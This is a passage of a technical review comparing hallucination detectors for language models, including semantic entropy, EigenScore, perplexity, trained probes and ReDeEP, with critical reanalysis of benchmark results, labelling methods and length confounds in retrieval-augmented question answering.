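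The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets.

| Score | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

EigenScore scores higher than semantic entropy on both models under ROUGE, but lower on both under the judge. Its largest fall when switching from ROUGE to the judge was with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.873 to 0.669, while semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729. The paper gives EigenScore's fall as 30.4%, but this divides the difference by the lower figure. Relative to the original 0.873, the fall is 23%. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, it is more informative to compare how much of their margin above 0.5 the two methods lost, which was 55% for EigenScore and 32% for semantic entropy.

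ROUGE-L goes wrong mainly by penalising long answers. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it, the score is 2/(n + 1), which drops below 0.3 once the answer has six words. In one of the paper's examples, the reference is "1813" and the correct answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores only 0.15. Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% when scored by ROUGE and 39.0% when scored by the judge. If the judge is right, at least a third of the "errors" that the detectors had to find were correct answers.

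The gap narrowed when the prompt included five examples of short answers. EigenScore's average drop went from 0.16 to 0.07 with Mistral and from 0.08 to 0.01 with Llama. So the size of the problem depends on how briefly a model answers, and it may have been smaller for the models in the original EigenScore paper if they kept their answers short. The 2024 results for semantic entropy avoid this problem because GPT-4 graded those answers.

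Three people graded 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers to check the judge. The judge's agreement with them was 0.72, and ROUGE's was 0.14. The annotators agreed with about 74% of the judge's hallucination labels and 40% of ROUGE's. But the researchers chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the gap between the two methods is larger here than it would be on ordinary answers.

The printed figures also appear inconsistent. According to the table, both methods caught 95.7% of the hallucinations. If they disagreed about every answer, exactly one of them would catch each hallucination, and the two shares would add up to 100%. Either the sample included some answers on which they agreed, or the table contains an error.

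### How much of the signal is length

With Mistral on NQ-Open, the length of the graded answer predicted ROUGE's labels with an AUROC of 0.934, higher than any of the detectors. Length predicted the judge's labels with an AUROC of only 0.634. A detector can therefore do very well under ROUGE just by giving long answers high scores.

EigenScore correlated strongly with answer length, at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. One likely reason is that identical sampled answers lower EigenScore, and long answers are rarely identical. Semantic entropy ignores wording, so it should depend less on length.

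Janiak and colleagues then used length as a detector in its own right. These are average AUROCs under the judge's labels, with example answers in the prompt:

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Mean length of the ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of their lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Mean length scores higher than EigenScore on Mistral and 0.03 lower on Llama. Semantic entropy scores higher than mean length on both models, by 0.05 on Mistral and 0.02 on Llama. Without the example answers, these margins grow to 0.08 and 0.07.

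This result is damaging for EigenScore, which needs access to hidden states but does little or no better than counting tokens in the same samples. EigenScore may still measure more than length, because a correlation of 0.83 means that length accounts for 68% of the variation in the score, and the remaining 32% could carry information about correctness. One could test this by comparing right and wrong answers of equal length, or by checking whether EigenScore improves a prediction that already uses length, but the paper reports neither test.

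Length may also be real evidence of error. The answers that the judge marked wrong were longer and varied more in length, perhaps because an uncertain model adds context or qualifications. A detector that tracks length would then be picking up a sign of error, but a user could get the same sign with less computation by measuring length directly.

Counting refusals as errors probably favours length over semantic entropy. With example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions and 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions, which is about 27% of its errors on each dataset. A reply such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a name or a date, so it should be easy to detect by length. But if a model refuses in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0. Counting refusals as errors would also be wrong where a source lacks the answer.

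### Confident misconceptions

Errors that a model makes consistently should be common on TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a right and a wrong answer to each question and trained a probe on the hidden state of the answer's last token. Across 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC on questions it had not seen in training was between 0.80 and 0.97. For four of the models, they also report results for semantic entropy and P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that an answer is true.

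| Model | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Cho and colleagues explain that a model that has learned a misconception gives the wrong answer confidently, so any score based on its output reflects what the model learned, not whether it is correct. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that semantic entropy was no better than chance at detecting errors that models made consistently.

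The semantic entropy column may instead reflect the design of the test, however. The benchmark supplied the answers, as in Aiersilan's test of EigenScore, so a score computed from fresh samples can hardly separate a right answer from a wrong one, even if the model has no misconception.

P(True) is a fairer comparison because the model judges the supplied answer. With Qwen2 7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary datasets, about the same as a simple method based on hidden states (0.91 to 0.97). On TruthfulQA, P(True) fell to 0.48, while the hidden-state method scored 0.93. This is better evidence that hidden states can reveal a misconception that the model's stated confidence does not.

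In the 2026 benchmark *OpenHalDet*, models write their own answers to TruthfulQA instead of being scored on supplied ones. Averaged over four models, semantic entropy scored 0.57 and a trained probe 0.78. So semantic entropy does seem weak on misconceptions, despite the flaw in the earlier comparison. The probe still has an advantage, but a smaller one than in the comparison with supplied answers.

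### Whether the probes work on new data

Cho and colleagues found that an even simpler rule works about as well as a trained probe. The rule reduces the hidden states to a few dimensions, averages them separately for right and wrong answers, and checks which average a new answer is closer to. Across nine models, its AUROC was within about 0.02 of the probe's. With GPT-2, 25 labelled answers were enough to reach 90% of the AUROC reached with the full training set.

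The rule takes little compute to train, but it depends on right and wrong answers being separated in the same direction in every dataset, and they are not. When the researchers trained a probe only on TruthfulQA and tested it on science questions, commonsense questions and factual claims, its average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets and testing on one left out of training raised this from 0.66 to 0.905 for Qwen2 7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral 7B. The three GPT-2 models barely improved and stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. All the models that improved substantially were larger and tuned to follow instructions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of tuning.

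HaluEval, the only dataset in the study whose questions come with a passage, gave the worst result. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, so they tended to rank good answers below bad ones. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. The two kinds of probe had learned almost perpendicular directions.

One reading is that recognising a popular misconception and recognising an answer that conflicts with a passage are separate skills for a probe. But Janiak and colleagues found that HaluEval's wrong answers also tend to be longer than its right ones, so some of that 0.99 may come from length. Cho and colleagues ruled length out on TruthfulQA, where a probe that used only length scored 0.54. Either way, a high score on the training dataset is weak evidence of how a probe will do on other datasets, and detectors have the same problem with new data in RAGTruth.

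### Step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Cheng and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions, where they could measure the model's confidence by the probability of each option. On a set of school science questions, the prompting raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%. The entropy over the options fell by 72%, and the AUROC for separating right from wrong choices fell from 0.86 to 0.77.

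The model writes an argument for an option before choosing it, so it can choose a wrong option with high confidence. A change in the mix of errors may also have contributed, as with larger models, if reasoning mainly corrects answers the model was unsure about.

The main experiment covered eight detectors, four models, three ways of prompting for reasoning, four datasets and two ways of labelling answers, which makes 768 combinations. AUROC fell in 440 of them, or 57%. The counts for individual detectors give only limited support to the view that consistency methods, among which Cheng and colleagues include EigenScore, hold up best:

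| Detector | Combinations in which AUROC fell, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Attention Score | 41 |
| EigenScore | 48 |
| Hidden Score | 53 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 56 |
| Perplexity | 64 |

SelfCheckGPT is a consistency method because it checks whether other samples contradict the answer, yet its AUROC fell more often than either LLM-Check score's. EigenScore's AUROC fell in exactly half of the combinations, as expected if reasoning had no overall effect on it. The counts don't show how large each change was.

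Only one of the four datasets, made up of news articles to summarise, supplied a source. On that dataset, AUROC fell in 11 of 24 combinations for EigenScore, 18 for perplexity and 19 for the Attention Score. The labels came from comparing each summary with a reference summary, so they do not measure whether the article supports the summary.

The study did not include semantic entropy, but one of its examples suggests why sampling can still help. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model that reasoned step by step answered incorrectly, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Three of the 15 answers sampled for EigenScore named the right film, *The Kentuckian*. Each sample contains a new chain of reasoning, so the answers can differ even when the model sounds certain in every one.

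### One protocol, with and without a source

In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. They used GPT-4o mini to label the answers and excluded refusals from scoring. Sampling-based methods used five samples.

The table averages the published AUROCs over the four models. Besides semantic entropy, EigenScore and perplexity, it includes SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model, self-evaluation (the model grades its own answer) and SAPLMA, a probe trained on answers marked right or wrong.

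| Dataset | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | SelfCheckGPT | Perplexity | Self-evaluation | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No source** | | | | | | |
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| **Source supplied** | | | | | | |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
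| CoQA | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| RAGTruth | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

On the six datasets with a source, semantic entropy averages 0.59 and EigenScore 0.60, compared with 0.67 for perplexity, 0.71 for self-evaluation and 0.75 for the probe. Both do clearly better on TriviaQA, which has no source. But they also do badly on TruthfulQA, which has no source either, so the source is not the only thing that affects their scores. The datasets also differ in subject, answer length and difficulty.

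*OpenHalDet*'s figures for semantic entropy are probably too low. Li and colleagues report 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, while Janiak and colleagues found 0.83 with the same model and judge. *OpenHalDet* uses half as many samples and weights each one by the likelihood of the whole sequence, apparently without adjusting for length. This would do the most harm on tasks with long answers, such as summaries, because one sample can take nearly all the weight. Suppose two 100-token answers have different meanings, and their tokens have average probabilities of 0.80 and 0.82. The second answer gets 92% of the weight, and the entropy is 0.27 instead of the 0.69 it would be if the two meanings had equal weight.

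The benchmark's version of EigenScore also differs from the original in using the last layer and averaging over the answer's tokens, both of which worked worse in the original tests. Its version of Kossen and colleagues' entropy probe is trained to predict whether answers are correct, not their semantic entropy, so its results are not evidence about their method.

The researchers also chose the direction of each score on the test set. If high semantic entropy was associated with better answers on a dataset, they would reverse the score, so no AUROC in the benchmark is below 0.5. This makes weak detectors look slightly better than they are. With only 200 XSum summaries for Llama 3.2 3B, an AUROC of 0.53 is hard to distinguish from chance.

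SAPLMA has an advantage because it is trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest. Cho and colleagues' results suggest that it would do worse on an unfamiliar dataset. Self-evaluation needs no such training, and it beats semantic entropy on all six datasets with a source, by 0.03 on RAGTruth and by 0.18 on SQuAD 2.0. The model receives the source again when it grades its answer, so it may detect a conflict between the two.

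SQuAD 2.0 includes the questions that the original tests left out because the passage doesn't answer them. Semantic entropy's 0.61 there is consistent with models repeatedly giving the same tempting wrong answer, but the benchmark has no separate scores for those questions. The probe's 0.84 should also be read with caution, because a probe could score well by recognising unanswerable questions without checking what the answer says. Refusals don't count, so almost any remaining answer to such a question should be wrong.

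The labels are a limitation for every dataset with a source. The judge sees the source, but its instructions are to accept an answer that matches a reference and to reject one that matches a known wrong answer or introduces fabricated facts. A true statement that goes beyond the document might therefore pass. Even RAGTruth's labels come from this judge rather than the dataset's human annotators, because the models wrote new answers.

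Li and colleagues found similar results with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the datasets where they tested it. Semantic entropy scored 0.70 on TriviaQA and 0.59 on SQuAD 2.0, while SAPLMA scored 0.87 and 0.82, respectively.

The ranking changes somewhat on other tasks. On mathematics, EigenScore reached 0.66 to 0.82 with the four main models, ahead of semantic entropy at 0.51 to 0.62. On choosing a software tool and writing its command, SAPLMA reached 0.86 to 0.93, and semantic entropy 0.58 to 0.63.

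Sampling is also slow. On Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy took 444 seconds per 100 examples and EigenScore took 434, while perplexity took 4.5. Perplexity also scored higher than both on seven of the eight datasets in the table and about the same on HotpotQA.

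## Experiments that add a document to the question

In *OpenHalDet*, the datasets with a source contain different questions from those without one, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of a document. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) asked Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B the same questions with and without a document.

### The same questions with different documents

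The researchers used about 3,000 questions from each of three datasets: NQ-Open, TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about lesser-known people and things. The models answered with no document, with a random one, with documents from three search methods, and with the document known to contain the answer. For each prompt, the researchers sampled ten answers to compute the uncertainty scores. They graded the model's most likely answer by whether it exactly matched a reference answer, so an answer graded wrong could still be supported by the document.

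They tested seven scores, including semantic entropy but not EigenScore. One of the seven, EigV, is easy to confuse with EigenScore because both use eigenvalues. But EigV computes them from similarities between the texts of the answers, as judged by an entailment model, and not from hidden states. EigV is 1 when all ten answers mean the same thing and 10 when they are all unrelated.

They use the 2023 formula for semantic entropy and do not rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, so scores can exceed the discrete version's maximum of 2.30, and unanimous answers do not necessarily score 0. These are the averages, with Contriever, a neural search model, standing for the three search methods:

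| Dataset and model | No document | Random document | Document from Contriever | Right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama 2 | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.30 | 3.19 |
| PopQA, Mistral | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.53 | 3.26 |
| NQ-Open, Llama 2 | 5.40 | 5.09 | 4.20 | 3.88 |
| NQ-Open, Mistral | 5.61 | 4.37 | 4.33 | 4.05 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 | 4.39 | 4.48 | 3.85 | 3.73 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 4.29 | 4.27 | 3.74 | 3.67 |

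With Mistral on PopQA, a random document lowered semantic entropy by 80% as much as the right document did. EigV fell from 4.18 to 1.08 with either document, so the answers were almost unanimous even when the document was useless. On TriviaQA, by contrast, a random document hardly changed semantic entropy.

Refusals, which Yeh and Li found to be common with random documents, could explain some of this, because ten refusals all mean much the same thing. Soudani and colleagues do not report how often their models refused. Also, only the prompt with a document limited answers to ten tokens. Shorter answers have less room to vary, so the limit may account for part of the fall. It can't explain differences between documents, such as Mistral's fall from 3.73 to 3.26 on PopQA, because those prompts had the same limit.

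A lower average score does not necessarily reduce AUROC, which depends only on how the scores are ranked. But an alarm threshold set on questions without documents would produce fewer alarms after a search system was added, even if the search returned nothing useful. Soudani and colleagues also found that adding a document often lowered AUROC, unless it was the right document.

### Five axioms

Soudani and colleagues propose five axioms for how an uncertainty score should change when a model receives a document. Their example is the question "What is the name of Manchester United's stadium?", with Old Trafford as the right answer and Wembley Stadium as the wrong one.

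| Axiom | Answer without the document | Answer with the document | What the document says | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | fall |
| 2 | Wembley | Wembley | Old Trafford | rise |
| 3 | Wembley | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | fall |
| 4 | Old Trafford | Wembley | Old Trafford | rise |
| 5 | Either | The same | Nothing relevant | stay about the same |

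The axioms assume that the document is factually correct and does not contradict itself, so any answer it supports is true and any answer it contradicts is false. Axioms 3 and 4 then follow from requiring false answers to always score higher than true ones. The other three are based on intuition, and axiom 2 doesn't seem necessary for good detection. "Wembley" is wrong both times, so a detector could correctly give it the same high score each time.

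The assumption fails for the clinic's outdated notice, which gives the opening time as 9 although the clinic now opens at 8. If the model switches from "8" to "9" after reading the notice, axiom 3 requires the uncertainty to fall. That is appropriate if the user wants to know what the notice says, but not if the user wants to know when the clinic opens.

Axiom 5 has a different problem. If the document never mentions the stadium, "Old Trafford" is true but unsupported. A detector of unsupported answers should then raise its score, which would break the axiom.

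### Tests of the axioms

These are the average changes in semantic entropy for Llama 2 on PopQA, using documents from BM25, a search method that matches words:

| Axiom | Without the document | With the document | Required change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.78 | 3.21 | fall |
| 2 | 4.16 | 3.55 | rise |
| 3 | 4.89 | 3.02 | fall |
| 4 | 4.15 | 3.55 | rise |

The score fell in all four cases. It satisfies axioms 1 and 3, but perhaps only because adding a document lowers it almost regardless of what happens to the answer. When retrieval changed a right answer to a wrong one (axiom 4), the model's answers became more consistent.

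On TriviaQA with BM25, semantic entropy did rise slightly in the axiom 4 cases, as the axiom requires. It went from 4.16 to 4.31 with Llama 2 and from 4.17 to 4.36 with Mistral, though only Mistral's rise was statistically significant. Axiom 4 cases are also fairly rare. The paper's percentages imply that BM25 retrieval turned a right answer wrong on about 176 of the 3,000 PopQA questions with Llama 2.

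A score can break the axioms and still be useful. With the document present, the wrong answers in the table average 3.55 and the right ones 3.02 or 3.21, so wrong answers still tend to score higher. AUROC depends on this difference between questions, while the axioms compare scores for the same question with and without the document. With documents retrieved by Contriever, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.64 for Llama 2 on PopQA, which is weak but better than chance.

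The figures in the table also depend on how the researchers identified each case. For axiom 4, they looked for cases where the answer matched the reference without the document but not with it. They did not check whether the document contradicted the new answer. A retrieved page could support the wrong answer, in which case a detector of unsupported answers should give low uncertainty.

Soudani and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the test, in which an entailment model compared the answers with the document. With Llama 2, semantic entropy fell in the axiom 4 cases for all nine combinations of dataset and document type that they report, including those with TriviaQA. The second version provides better evidence about support than the first. It shows that a model can become more consistent when it moves to an answer that the document contradicts.

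The results for Axiom 5 were different. When a random document left the answer unchanged, semantic entropy rose in five of six combinations of model and dataset. With Llama 2 on PopQA, it rose from 3.90 to 4.32. The average over all PopQA questions fell, however, so semantic entropy must have fallen on questions where the random document changed the answer.

The researchers counted axiom 5 as satisfied when the change was not statistically significant, so it is easier to pass when there are few cases. On PopQA with Llama 2, the entropy of the wording rose from 0.897 to 0.909 and failed, while a variant of semantic entropy that gives more weight to important tokens rose from 4.30 to 4.59 and passed.

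### Weighting entropy by a check against the document

Soudani and colleagues used the axioms to design a correction, which multiplies the uncertainty score U by a factor that depends on the document:

adjusted score = (1.2 − α) × U

α = 0.05 × E + 0.05 × S₁ + 0.90 × S₂

Here E measures how closely the answers given with and without the document agree, S₁ measures how well the document supports the answer given without it, and S₂ measures how well the document supports the answer given with it. All three lie between 0 and 1. Computing S₁ and S₂ with MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a document supports a sentence, gave the best results.

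Suppose the clinic's notice lists 9, but a model answers "8" without seeing it. If the model switches to "9" after reading the notice, α is 0.90 and the correction multiplies the entropy by 0.30. If it keeps answering "8", α is 0.05 and the factor is 1.15. At equal entropy, the unsupported answer scores almost four times as high as the supported one.

The table gives semantic entropy's AUROC before and after the correction, with documents from Contriever.

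| Dataset | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.675 | 0.759 | 0.657 | 0.697 |
| TriviaQA | 0.734 | 0.798 | 0.788 | 0.777 |
| PopQA | 0.638 | 0.725 | 0.685 | 0.701 |

AUROC rose in five of the six combinations, by up to 0.09. This fits the argument about the two notices, that comparing answers directly with the document adds information the answers alone do not contain. But the reported results do not include MiniCheck on its own, so we can't tell how much the entropy still contributes. With Llama 2, the corrected EigV came within 0.03 of corrected semantic entropy on every dataset, which suggests that the choice of uncertainty score matters less once MiniCheck is used.

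Multiplication also has a drawback for discrete semantic entropy. When a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, the entropy is 0, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at 0. The version that Soudani and colleagues used avoids this problem because it retains the token probabilities. Adding a penalty for lack of support, instead of multiplying by that penalty, would avoid the problem for both versions.

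The correction did much less for axiom 2. On NQ-Open with Llama 2, the share of cases that satisfied it fell from 33.7% to 32.5%. One reason is that the factor is never above 1.2, which is often too small to offset the drop in the score that a document causes. In the BM25 example, semantic entropy fell from 4.16 to 3.55, and a factor of 1.15 raises it only to 4.08. So AUROC can improve a good deal without the score satisfying all the axioms.

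### Misleading passages

A detector could also help a system choose among retrieved passages. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B ten passages one at a time and collected one answer per passage. The simplest rule is to keep the answer whose first token has the lowest entropy. Over 5,008 questions from five datasets, answers chosen this way had an average F1 (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) of 0.515, compared with 0.477 for answers from the search engine's top passage and 0.327 for answers from a random one.

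But the rule did not avoid misleading passages. Hsu and colleagues classed a passage as misleading if two language models independently judged it to be, and as supporting if the answer the model gave from it exactly matched a reference answer. Misleading passages had an average entropy of 1.22, compared with 1.33 for the others. The rule chose a misleading passage for 30.3% of questions, slightly more than the 28.9% expected from a random choice.

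A rule can improve the answers while choosing misleading passages more often if it also chooses fewer passages that are neither supporting nor misleading. The exact-match rate gives the approximate share of supporting passages, and subtracting this and the misleading share from the total gives the approximate share that were neither.

| Passage | Random choice | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 23.5% | 40.4% |
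| Misleading | 28.9% | 30.3% |
| Neither | 47.6% | 29.3% |

Choosing passages by low entropy mainly helps avoid useless ones. Misleading passages then account for about 51% of the wrong answers, up from 38% when passages are chosen at random. The average of 1.33 for the "others" covers both useless and supporting passages, so it does not show that misleading passages produce lower entropy than supporting ones.

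Hsu and colleagues describe the model as confidently wrong, which is fair if the aim is a true answer. But if the model repeats a false statement from a passage, the passage supports the answer. Other misleading passages are about a similar person or place, and an answer drawn from one of these may be both wrong and unsupported. The study doesn't separate wrong answers that the passage supports from those it doesn't.

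The researchers also tried using semantic entropy and EigenScore to choose a passage, each with five samples. EigenScore's choices gave an F1 of 0.482, close to that of the search engine's top passage. Semantic entropy reached 0.510, but its scores tied on 62% to 79% of questions, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the search engine's ranking. When they broke ties at random, F1 fell to 0.477, no better than always taking the top passage. Ties were common because the samples agreed so often that ten passages typically produced only about two different scores.

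Hsu and colleagues improved the entropy rule by using reinforcement learning to find a warning to insert after each passage. The warning said that the passage may concern a similar subject or contain outdated information. It raised entropy by an average of 0.258 on passages that led to wrong answers and by 0.007 on those that led to right ones. The share of misleading choices fell to 26.0% and F1 rose to 0.534. A warning the researchers wrote by hand did not help.

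*When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) examines misleading retrieval in a medical system that uses earlier cases to help write chest X-ray reports. For 24 of 28 normal scans, the search returned an abnormal case, and the system reproduced that case's findings, often word for word. The paper's conclusions do not concern uncertainty scores, but a copied finding could easily become an error that the system repeats across samples.

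### Token entropy on financial filings

In *Beyond the Context Window*, Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger link between entropy and hallucination. Across 2,000 answers about financial regulatory filings, the average token entropy over the first 30 tokens of an answer had a correlation of 0.85 with hallucination. Of the answers with entropy below 0.6, 94% were grounded, while 72% of those above 1.8 were hallucinations.

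The study's correlation is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, to raise entropy, the researchers gave the model "hard negatives", which are retrieved passages that resemble the query but are factually wrong. If these passages also cause errors, the correlation is partly a result of the test's design. Second, the researchers don't explain who or what judged the 2,000 answers.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with a yes-or-no label. If half the answers came from the low-entropy group and half from the high-entropy group, and entropy did not vary within either group, the correlation would be about 0.68. The label was probably a graded score, or the correlation used averages over groups of answers, which tend to correlate more strongly than individual answers.

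Olufadewa and colleagues used entropy to decide which questions to send to a more expensive model that reads the full documents. On one benchmark, this raised accuracy from 41.2% to 56.9%, while the expensive model alone scored 58.4%. The system forwarded 18.2% of questions overall. If that share applies to this benchmark, about 86% of the forwarded questions must have gone from wrong to right, which is surprisingly high for a model that gets only 58.4% of all questions right. I would not put much weight on the 0.85 without clearer labels.

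Differences in method may also partly explain why this result seems to conflict with *LODESTAR*. Olufadewa and colleagues inspected 100 high-entropy failures and traced 67 to a top passage that was related to the question but factually contradictory, whereas in *LODESTAR* entropy was slightly lower with misleading passages than with the rest. But *LODESTAR* gave the model one passage at a time. When the prompt contains several passages, a misleading one can conflict with the others and raise the entropy. The inspection also covered only high-entropy failures, so it could not measure how many misleading passages produced confident errors.

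### Errors judged by support

In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) labelled answers by whether the retrieved passages supported them. In one test, they had models make a single unsupported change to an answer, such as a different name or date, and matched the altered answers with faithful ones of similar length. Perplexity separated the two with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 across four models and two datasets. Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in six of the eight model-dataset combinations.

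The errors in that test were artificial, and a model may assign a lower probability to a detail it inserts on request than to a mistake it makes by itself. When Ansari and Agrahari used errors that models made naturally when given only one retrieved passage, perplexity's AUROC fell to 0.285 for Gemma 3 4B on HotpotQA and 0.200 for Qwen2.5 14B on SQuAD. Unsupported answers tended to look more certain than supported ones. In some of them, the model filled in the answer from its training. In others, it declined to answer but repeated unsupported names from the question.

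With two passages, AUROC rose to about 0.75 in both cases. Each test had only 100 answers, and just seven of Qwen's answers with one passage were supported, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the reversal suggests that studies may disagree because entropy and perplexity work better when the passages contain enough information to make an unsupported answer improbable. On 875 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, perplexity averaged only 0.584.

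*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy and EigenScore themselves with a source in the prompt. The table gives the range of AUROCs across three models for RAGTruth and six models for the other datasets.

| Task | Semantic entropy | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions | 0.53–0.62 | 0.58–0.60 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 0.52–0.57 | 0.51–0.57 |
| XSum summaries | 0.61–0.67 | 0.52–0.66 |
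| CoQA questions | 0.64–0.82 | 0.55–0.73 |

Both detectors were only slightly better than chance on RAGTruth, whose human labels bear most directly on whether the source supports an answer. Average token entropy did a little better on the RAGTruth questions, at 0.62 to 0.65, but this falls far short of the close relationship that Olufadewa and colleagues report.

Answer length may be part of the reason. RAGTruth answers are long and can contain one unsupported detail among many supported ones, but semantic entropy and EigenScore each give one score for the whole answer. Both detectors did better on CoQA, where answers are short. Measuring semantic entropy claim by claim, with the source in the prompt, might therefore work better on RAGTruth than these figures suggest.

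## Detectors that read the model's use of the source from its internals

Semantic entropy and EigenScore, which measure how a model's answers differ from one another, did little better than chance on RAGTruth. A model's hidden states depend on the document in the prompt, so they could show whether an answer draws on it. Several detectors look for the part of the model that carries this information. The best known is ReDeEP, which Sun and colleagues designed to measure the document's influence separately from that of the model's training. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues later found that most of ReDeEP's success on RAGTruth comes from the mix of tasks in the dataset (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, 2025).

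### Answers with the unsupported parts marked

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains six models' answers to 2,965 prompts, 17,790 answers in total. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. For each prompt, the model had to answer an everyday question from three web passages, summarise a news article, or describe a restaurant or bar from structured data and a few customer reviews, a task known as data-to-text.

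Annotators marked every stretch of an answer that contradicted the source or added information to it. In one example, the best 3D ultrasound pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks of pregnancy according to the source passage, but the model's answer gives 20 to 32 weeks. Two annotators independently labeled each answer and agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination and 78.8% of the time on the exact stretch of text. Additions were much more common than contradictions. Additions that might be true carry an extra tag so researchers can study them separately.

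Annotators found hallucinations in 68.6% of the data-to-text answers and about 30% of the answers for other tasks. One reason for the difference is that the business data sometimes leave a field such as outdoor seating empty, and an answer that treats an empty field as "no" counts as a hallucination.

Each model wrote only one answer per prompt. As Dubanowska and colleagues point out, the labels therefore don't show whether the model would usually make the same mistake.

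### ReDeEP's two scores

Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms the result. Earlier research suggests that some heads mainly copy tokens from the prompt, and that feed-forward networks store much of what the model learned in training. Sun and colleagues built one score for the attention heads and another for the feed-forward networks.

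The external context score measures how closely the answer resembles the parts of the source that a head attends to. For each head and each token of the answer, the method takes these steps:

1. It finds the 10% of source tokens that receive the most attention from the head.
2. It averages the final-layer hidden states of those tokens.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between this average and the hidden state of the answer token. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

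The head's score is the average similarity over all the answer's tokens.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction. The logit lens turns a hidden state from partway through the model into probabilities for the next token. ReDeEP applies it just before and just after the network and compares the two sets of probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical.

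Suppose a notice gives a clinic's opening time as 9, and a network lowers the probability of "9" from 0.7 to 0.2 and raises the probability of "8" from 0.3 to 0.8. The divergence is 0.13, and it would be the same if the network made the reverse change. The score therefore shows how much the network changed the prediction, but not whether it moved the prediction away from the source.

ReDeEP combines the two scores as

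hallucination score = α Σ P − β Σ E

where P is the parametric knowledge score, summed over selected networks, and E is the external context score, summed over selected copying heads. Sun and colleagues call this a regression, but they set α to 1 and choose β, the number of heads and the number of networks separately for each model and dataset. On RAGTruth they used 1 head and 10 networks for Llama 2 7B, and 3 heads and 30 networks for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B has only 32 layers, so using 30 of its networks fits poorly with their view that the later ones are responsible.

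A faster version divides the source and the answer into chunks. For each answer chunk, it finds the source chunk that receives the most attention and compares the two using a separate embedding model. This version therefore relies partly on comparing texts, not only on attention.

Unlike semantic entropy, both versions can score the answer "8" differently under different notices. But "8" and "9" are both plausible opening times and may have similar hidden states, so the wrong time could get nearly as high a context score as the right one.

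### Correlations and interventions

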